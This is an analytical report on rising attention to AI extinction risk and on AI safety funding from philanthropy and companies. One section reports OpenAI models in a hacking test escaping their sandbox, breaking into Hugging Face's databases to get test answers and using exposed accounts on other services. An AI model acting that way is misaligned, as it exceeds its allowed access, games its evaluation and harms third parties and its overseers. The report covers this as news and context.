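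Such an index can show when interest rose and which of two terms was more popular, but not how many people searched. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in that place and period, then rescales the result so that the peak equals 100. If a term peaks in May 2023 and then reaches twice that level in 2026, the 2023 peak will appear as 50 on a new chart, although the number of searches in 2023 hasn't changed. A score of 100 for "AI extinction" on its own chart could also represent fewer searches than a score of 2 for "weather" on another.

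The timing of the ChatGPT jump is clearer than its size. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) shows search interest and the number of tweets about AI both rising rapidly from about December 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues say search interest rose by several orders of magnitude, but it is measured on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 100, which covers only two.

It is also hard to tell from search data why people are interested. After ChatGPT came out, the words most typical of tweets about AI included "memecoins" and "binance", so some of the new interest came from people trading cryptocurrencies. The problem is worse for ambiguous search terms. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that data for "attention", a technical term for part of a language model, contained a lot of unrelated searches. "AI safety" could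 have the same problem, since an office manager might search for it when looking for rules on chatbot use.

### The Hugging Face incident and the September warnings

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its internal databases and obtained login credentials. The company called the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

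OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later found that its models had also used a few exposed accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

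OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. That behavior resembles Bostrom's warning about badly specified goals more than films about machines that hate people. But OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and people at the company had chosen to run the test without the normal safeguards.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example of why it was needed. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

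The next jump in attention began with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. In early September he posted on X that frontier AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views by 9 September, when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

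Fortune (2026) compared this episode with four earlier ones and judged the political response faster and more bipartisan. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published his call for slower progress on 12 September, after the argument had begun.

All the news counts above end before these events, so the evidence for the 2026 jump is mainly bills, politicians' replies and view counts. View counts are easy to misread because one person can account for several views, and scrolling past a post may be enough to register one.

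### Four explanations for the rise

Visible progress in AI best explains the timing of the largest jump. Coverage rose sharply in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release and more than three months before the pause letter. Advocates had been warning about AI for over a decade, with help from a best-selling book, Hawking and Musk, yet the British press had published only about a dozen articles a year on AI and existential risk. Outlets that had barely covered AI also began to do so after ChatGPT's release. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample came from the six months before it.

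Progress in AI only partly explains why the coverage turned to extinction. Safety advocates already had an argument about that risk, and ChatGPT made editors willing to print it. A post on OODA Loop about the journalist Will Douglas Heaven's interviews with AI experts described public discussion as having gone in just six months from "Chatbots generate funny sea shanties" to "AI systems could cause human extinction". Few people would have drawn the second conclusion from using the chatbots of the time. Safety nonprofits organised the pause letter and the CAIS statement, which put that conclusion in the headlines, as did the warning from Hinton, a scientist alarmed by the technology's progress.

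Incidents explain little of the 2023 jump in attention but more of the 2026 one. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs *AIM*, an automated monitor of news reports about harm from AI. According to *AIM*, incidents have received more coverage over time but make up a falling share of all AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of the coverage while others have faded or come and gone. The Hugging Face breach stood out because it looked like an early case of something people had been predicting. It also gave AI companies a commercial reason to spend more on safety.

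Critics favour company publicity as the explanation for the jumps in attention. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the familiar charges that talk of extinction impresses investors and shapes regulation, as well as the charge that it helps companies avoid questions about copyright and surveillance. An essay in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat is easier for a company than dealing with harm it is already causing.

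Warnings about AI do not seem to be a good way for a company to get into the news. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study of 12,000 articles from 2025, found that Anthropic, despite its warnings, received 4% of the coverage of individual AI companies, while OpenAI received 22%. This is a rough test, since ChatGPT is much better known than Claude. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research showing that coverage of AI is mostly led by industry and positive in tone. Companies therefore shape the news mainly by promoting what their products can do.

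The events of 2026 fit the publicity explanation poorly. Hugging Face revealed the breach before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and a marketing department would be unlikely to announce that its company has no plan for controlling its future products. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as calculated fear marketing, while others saw it as a public relations disaster. If the marketing explanation covers such a damaging admission, it could be applied to almost any warning.

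### Would it have happened without the movement?

Some sceptics think events would have gone much the same way if nobody had founded an AI safety organisation. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made the idea of dangerous machines familiar, so rapid progress would have frightened people anyway. Companies would have studied how their models work because customers dislike unreliable products. Governments that set up safety institutes often talk more about deepfakes and jobs than about extinction, which suggests they had other reasons to act.

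The films are weak evidence against the AI safety movement's influence, because *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and no legislature responded by trying to ban superintelligence. But MIRI's warnings had no such result for two decades either. A better argument for the movement's influence is that it had people, arguments and draft laws ready when the public began to pay attention. ControlAI wrote the bill that Sobel introduced in Parliament, and people who entered the field through the movement helped staff safety institutes and independent evaluators. Others might have done this work eventually, but even a year or two of delay matters when the technology is moving quickly.

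The movement may also have sped up the development of AI. Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Musk as a response to a fear they shared. Without that fear, there might have been no OpenAI, and perhaps no ChatGPT in 2022. The warnings would then have reached the public later, but the danger might also have arrived later. There is no way to test this. There is stronger evidence that the movement influenced what people said and did once they were paying attention than that it caused them to pay attention.

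### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) likewise argue that talk of existential risk hinders regulation of present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, makes technology executives prominent in debates about regulation, and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. For each effect, a critic has to show that it is real, that talk of existential risk causes it, and that it reduces attention to present harms. Investment, for example, could be rising simply because AI products sell. Companies also talk publicly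 about immediate harms, because those can damage their brands.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI's existential risks distract readers from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for gender and political ideology. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

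Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
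|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

The only fall in the table is the 0.42-point drop in perceived impact in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The impact ratings also look crude, since people gave existential risks about the same score as immediate harms. Only the 0.18-point rise in February clearly survived the adjustment, and it goes against the distraction argument.

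The experiments have limits. Participants read a handful of headlines once, so the results are weak evidence of the effect of years of coverage. They also rated each harm separately, as in many polls, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another. Newspapers have limited space, so an article about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software.

Many critics worry more about institutions than about readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review also notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

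The limited evidence on institutions gives the critics little support. In Sweden, opinion articles about short-term risks increased faster than those about long-term risks, and many of the AI laws passed since 2023 deal with present harms such as fake intimate images. This doesn't settle the matter, because legislators might have passed even more of these laws if nobody had mentioned extinction. Crowding out is more plausible for money than for opinions, because a foundation can spend a dollar only once. But a grant for research on catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have paid for that work.

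## Grant records: philanthropic funding from 2015 to 2026

Philanthropists gave a few million dollars to AI safety in 2015 and more than half a billion in 2025, and they are on course to commit well over a billion in 2026. Grant records are the best evidence of that growth, though they are a better guide to when funders made awards than to when the work took place.

### Totals by year

No one has used the same method to track the field's funding every year since 2015, so a yearly series has to combine estimates that count different things. AI Impacts covered the early years and made a forecast for 2017. Later writers usually quote that forecast as about $9 million, but the figure in AI Impacts' chart is higher, at $10.5 million, partly because it includes a guess of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills.

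McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, collects other estimates and adds up grants from funders' databases. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives its own totals for 2024 onwards. The widest recent list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), covers 13 funders and comes from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. The bulletin's earlier July version also shows how some of the estimates were made.

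| Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending, including researchers at companies | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending, including researchers at companies | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | About $9 million | Forecast made early that year | AI Impacts estimate, cited by McAleese |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement | 80,000 Hours, cited by McAleese |
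| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk | Toby Ord, cited by McAleese |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Grants from three funders | McAleese |
| 2024 | About $240 million | Commitments from three funders | Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the July bulletin |
| 2025 | About $566 million | Donations listed for eight funders | Manifund |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Donations expected from 13 funders | Manifund |

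80,000 Hours is the careers organisation of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The 2023 total consists of $46 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of SFF's money. For 2024, I count $168 million from Coefficient Giving, $41 million from SFF, and roughly $30 million that the adviser Longview Philanthropy directed for donors.

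The totals for 2023 and 2024 use different definitions, so funding did not really triple between those years. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and supporting the organisations they join. Its spending on technical safety alone was $46 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By coincidence, McAleese gives the same figure for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023. Comparing McAleese's figure with the 2024 figures would wrongly suggest that its giving had stood still, if the $46 million were used, or nearly quadrupled, if the $168 million were used.

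Any total for 2021 depends on how one gift is counted. That year the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's list combined gave in 2025. McAleese leaves it out of the yearly chart. A commenter on the overview expected the institute to spend far less than $30 million in 2024, so recording the whole gift in 2021 would show a huge spike in funding without a matching rise in research.

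### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It accepted only about 4% of applications, but McAleese estimates that it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, not far below the estimate for all of 2019.

The awards included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for work on alignment theory. AI Impacts received $250,000 towards its survey of AI researchers. Another $490,000 paid for a programme that taught students about safety in machine learning.

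FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of the FTX Future Fund had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. A group that had hired two researchers on the promise of a grant now had to pay their salaries without it.

The administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made shortly before it failed. According to McAleese, grantees had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. The Alignment Research Center, which was testing AI models for dangerous abilities, chose to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

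Open Philanthropy invited FTX grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it instead. With more applicants now competing for its money, it paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much stricter to be. This also hurt groups that had never applied to FTX.

The collapse also made the statistics less reliable. McAleese warns that the $32 million figure may be too high, because FTX may never have paid some of the grants in its database. Old totals still include grants that recipients later returned.

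### Adding up the bulletin

Manifund's November table shows how much of the recent growth comes from a few funders, and how firm each figure is.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials, since removed |
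| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly grants it has already recommended |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mixed |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** | |

The 2025 total is 63 times the $9 million forecast for 2017, so funding grew by an average of 68% a year over those eight years. The July bulletin's 2025 column added up to $554 million, which would make the average annual growth 67%.

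Because the growth rate is averaged over eight years, an error in the 2025 total changes it relatively little. If the true total were only half of $566 million, growth would still have averaged 54% a year. The 2017 figure also includes about $2.1 million for safety researchers at companies, whom the bulletin leaves out. Removing them lowers the starting point and, with the full $566 million for 2025, raises the growth rate to about 73%.

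Growth also sped up over the period. In the yearly table, funding grew by about 44% a year from 2017 to 2023 and by about 165% a year from 2023 to 2025, though the change in definitions accounts for some of the acceleration. Coefficient Giving's series is better evidence of the acceleration because it covers one funder and uses the same categories throughout. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

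Even the funder did not expect this. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the annual letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would focus on starting organisations that could use more money later.

### What the totals get wrong

Double counting is the most obvious problem, but probably one of the smallest. If Coefficient Giving gives $1 million to the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which passes it on to researchers, the money can appear in two rows. Manifund acknowledges this but thinks it makes little difference. Five of the smaller funders mainly pass on other donors' money: Lightcone Commons, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. Even if every dollar they expect to give in 2026 also appeared in another row, removing the duplicates would lower the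 total by only $108 million, or 6%.

Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals makes the error much larger. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences among the research group's principal supporters. All three already have their own rows in the bulletin, so adding the $30 million could count their grants twice.

Treating commitments as annual spending matters more. Coefficient Giving's grant-makers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert that control. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These commitments total at least $138 million but fund only about $58 million of work a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the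 AI IPOs*, describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant, which is close to one year's share of the $70 million.

When funding is growing quickly, funders commit much more money in a year than is spent on research that year. For example, Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, was more than three times the forecast for the entire field's spending that year, but the money covered three years. AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by assuming that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016 and 31% in 2017.

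Some 2026 figures began as estimates made by doubling half a year's giving. Longview's website showed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The July bulletin doubled the difference to estimate about $350 million for the year. This method can mislead because large grants do not arrive evenly, and a running total can also jump when someone updates an old number. By November, Manifund had cut the estimate to $200 million.

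That correction removed $150 million, but the bulletin's overall total still rose slightly, which makes the total look steadier than the estimates behind it. Manifund had added Astralis, which funds safety work in Europe and Asia, and had raised its figures for several other funders. SFF had expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million.

Longview's figures for 2025 are also inconsistent. Manifund's table lists $60 million, while its notes give more than $75 million. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for one of Longview's funds, gives more than $50 million, but this includes work on nuclear weapons. Some of the difference may come from counting on different dates.

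Other funders have similarly broad remits. Macroscopic supports AI safety, animal welfare, and research on whether AI systems themselves could be harmed. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, and the foundation had not published a list of the programme's grants by 1 November. A strict definition of AI safety would exclude some of this money, but it is impossible to tell how much without seeing the grants.

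Omissions, by contrast, lower the totals. The bulletin has no row for the Future of Life Institute or for Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, which Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* mentions as a new donor making larger grants. It also has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which had given out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so the increase from 2025 to 2026 looks steeper than it was.

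Coefficient Giving's public database is also incomplete. On 1 November it listed about $287 million for 2026 in the two relevant funds, less than the organisation had committed in August alone. The organisation also invests in for-profit AI companies, and a search for AI safety grants would probably miss these investments. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

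Even with all these errors, the 2025 total is probably within a factor of two of the true figure. The 2026 total is a forecast of how much funders will promise, and that money will pay for work over several years.

### Two figures for 2024

Funding estimates differ most for 2024. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published by Coefficient Giving in October 2025, put philanthropic funding for climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security. But the three largest known funders gave about $240 million in 2024, and smaller funds might raise the total to $260 million.

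Private giving explains some of the gap, but not all of it. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors, and Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* notes that its database generally leaves out their money. According to the chief executive's letter, the money Coefficient Giving directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. The 2024 figure was therefore probably around $100 million, which covered every cause, including a large fund against lead poisoning. Adding all of it to the $260 million would still leave the total well short of $450 million.

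A broader definition might account for the rest. The multiple of 20 may also be imprecise. It fits the 2025 total of $566 million quite well, since climate philanthropy was 16 to 27 times that amount. If the total were $260 million, the multiple would have been 35 to 58.

The lower figure of $260 million also fits better with the same post's description of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. Their $168 million would be about 65% of $260 million, but only 22% to 37% of $450–750 million. So $260 million is a reasonable minimum for 2024, and no published list of grants supports a figure above $450 million.

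Either way, the comparison is out of date. If funders commit $1.85 billion in 2026 and climate giving has stayed the same, climate philanthropy will be only five to eight times as large. Philanthropy is also a small part of global climate spending, so the ratio is a poor measure of how neglected the two problems are overall.

### One funder's share

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Its giving is expected to more than double, but its share is falling because other funders' giving is growing faster.

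Several grantmaking organisations share the same few donors. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also provided $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026, and Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. A nonprofit with grants from all three may appear to have diverse support while depending on two donors.

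The rise in public attention had brought in few new large donors by the summer of 2026. According to the July bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Most of the growth up to then came from people who were already worried about AI and decided to give more. Astralis, which pools money from well over a dozen donors, is a partial exception.

When one funder provides most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and later judged that it had moved too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior staff, disappointing results from earlier grants had made it cautious, and it had taken too long to notice that more capable models were making safety experiments more useful. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting some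 of this work in the meantime, but that fund has raised only a little over $30 million since 2023.

Coefficient Giving then raised its technical safety funding to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If the field had had several funders of similar size, it might not have had to wait for one of them to change its mind.

### The Resolution grant

In July 2026, Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest the funder has ever made for AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The organisation plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical research on alignment, and to pay for the computing power and high salaries this requires.

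Only $108 million of the grant is firm. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The firm part includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so some of the money could also appear in another organisation's accounts. Depending on the purpose, one could reasonably record the grant as $160 million, $108 million or the amount Resolution has spent so far.

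Earlier grants were far smaller. McAleese found a median of about $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2024. Resolution's grant is more than 600 times that median and nearly half of the $336 million Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by then. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list from its grants database, includes a $37,000 grant to the nonprofit SecureBio to improve tests of AI models.

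Some small grants have produced large results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, now one of the field's main research training programmes. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A funder that makes hundreds of such grants can tolerate most of them failing, but a disappointing result at Resolution would waste a noticeable share of a year's funding.

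The Resolution grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve another grant, $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder wants to move quickly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because it is short of grant-makers. Less checking makes mistakes more likely, but holding back $52 million until Resolution has hired people limits how much money a mistake there could waste.

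Resolution also has only one funder so far, though it hopes to raise money from others. Relying on a single funder left FTX's grantees stranded. Coefficient Giving is a much sounder institution than FTX was, but Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. Both invested early in Anthropic. If AI companies lost most of their value, the field's two largest individual donors could become poorer at the same time, and so could the AI company employees who might otherwise replace them.

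One commenter on Chen's draft cited an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance that the leading companies' value or revenue would fall by about 80% within two years, but would have guessed higher. Another thought such a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. However, researchers could still lose their salaries, and AI could keep improving even if share prices fell.

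## Money from AI companies: safety budgets, grants and employees' gifts

AI companies employ safety researchers, make grants to outside ones, and have made their founders and staff rich enough to become major donors. In-house spending may well be the largest sum in the field, but outsiders can only guess at it. The grants are public and fairly small. Founders and staff have very large fortunes on paper, but those at Anthropic can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money will go to other causes.

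### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem, according to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). It also made an unusually specific promise of resources, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, and a team without enough of it can't run large experiments however many people it hires.

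Ten months later, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20%. The team received far less in OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets.

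Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

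It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the letter of its promise, because it never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and doubled that number every year. Over four years it would have 1,500 chip-years of computing (100 + 200 + 400 + 800). If the pledge meant 20 chips for the whole period, the team would get 80 chip-years, or 5.3% of the total. If it meant 20 chip-years spread over the four years, the team would get 5 chips at a time, or 1.3% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team a small and shrinking share of its computing.

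One of Kahn's sources described a still looser reading of the pledge, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under that reading, OpenAI was keeping the pledge until it closed the team. But managers who took the pledge seriously probably wouldn't have kept turning down requests from a team that was so far below 20%.

Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers from a separate team into its wider research arm. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. This has some merit, since researchers who work alongside the people training a model have a better chance of changing it. But once they are spread across the company, they no longer have a separate budget that somebody can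 check against a promise.

Outsiders can see departures more easily than budgets. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August 2024, John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and at least seven other researchers had also left, according to Fortune (2024). Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on how the company and society should prepare for advanced AI, left in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). These departures are good evidence of discontent at OpenAI, but they reveal little about how much the industry spends on safety, because researchers who leave one company often join another, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic within weeks.

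### Why nobody has a reliable total

Much safety work also makes a product better. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also makes it easier to sell. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping safety research inside the company. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* likewise describes the company's safety work as "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". It says OpenAI invests heavily but gives no amount.

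An accountant could count all of this shared work as safety spending, none of it, or only the part that the company would not have paid for anyway. The last count is the most useful for judging neglectedness, but it requires knowing what the company would have done if it cared only about profit, which even the company may not know.

Proposals for a minimum level of spending face the same difficulty. In October 2023 a group of researchers including Bengio and Hinton called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That would be a huge increase if the money went to research on loss of control. But a company could meet much of the target by relabelling its work on reliability, content filters and customer privacy. An outside auditor could prevent this only with an agreed definition of safety research, which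 the field doesn't have.

Anthropic's stock market listing has made more of its finances public, but US accounting rules don't require listed companies to report safety spending separately from other research spending. Anthropic's legal form doesn't set a minimum for safety spending either. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could argue that spending either 1% or 30% of the research budget on safety was a fair balance.

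Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, in order to make Anthropic look like a normal business. Investors would have little reason to expect the company to spend large sums on work that earns nothing. Mowshowitz is a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, but this emphasis would be unsurprising in a document written for people deciding whether to buy shares.

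The available figures do at least give a sense of scale. Some come from the company's accounts and others are little more than guesses.

| Figure | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Money Anthropic had raised before listing | $141 billion | Mowshowitz's summary of its finances |
| Anthropic's compute commitments | About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's rough total, with no yearly split |
| Anthropic's costs, third quarter of 2026 | About $15 billion | Calculated from $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted margin of 11% |
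| Philanthropy for AI safety, 2026 | $1.85 billion | Manifund's forecast of commitments |
| Anthropic's safety spending, if it were 1% of costs | About $600 million a year | An invented percentage, for illustration |

If only 1% of Anthropic's annual spending went to safety, that would still be more than the $566 million that Manifund lists for all philanthropic funders in 2025. The true share could be several times higher, and other companies also employ safety researchers. Estimates of the field's total funding that leave out companies can therefore be far too low.

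Safety spending and total AI investment are both uncertain, so the ratio between them is too. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) has the longest-running kind of investment series, going back to 2016, but it covers only private investors' money in unlisted companies. It omits companies' own research budgets, their spending on data centres, government money, and listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. Anthropic is now listed too, so the series will omit future investment in one of the largest AI companies. Even so, all the safety philanthropy expected in 2026 is about 0.2% of one company's compute commitments. Those commitments may take many years to pay, but no plausible correction would bring the two sums close together.

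### Grants to outside researchers

OpenAI's largest published cash grant for outside alignment research in recent years is small by these standards. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, the British government's research fund, which is enough for about 12 projects at the fund's average grant of £450,000.

The grant still had a clear effect. The British institute had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, and OpenAI did not interfere with the selection, so the money funded more projects that reviewers had already approved. OpenAI argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders can pursue theory that doesn't fit any company's plans. Outside work would be especially valuable if the methods companies now rely on stopped working on more capable systems.

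A $10 million fund backed by Google DeepMind and others supports research on multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Agents that each behave well alone can still cause harm as a group, much as trading programs can crash a market by reacting to one another's sales.

Nvidia's pledge to British researchers has a far larger stated value, but they will receive computing capacity instead of cash. On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker promised capacity worth $250 million over five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). British cloud companies will supply it, though Nvidia had not yet settled which ones or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The recipients include Imperial College and research programmes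 led by Oxford and University College London. They will study the safety of AI agents, the security of models that anyone can download, and defences against real-world threats.

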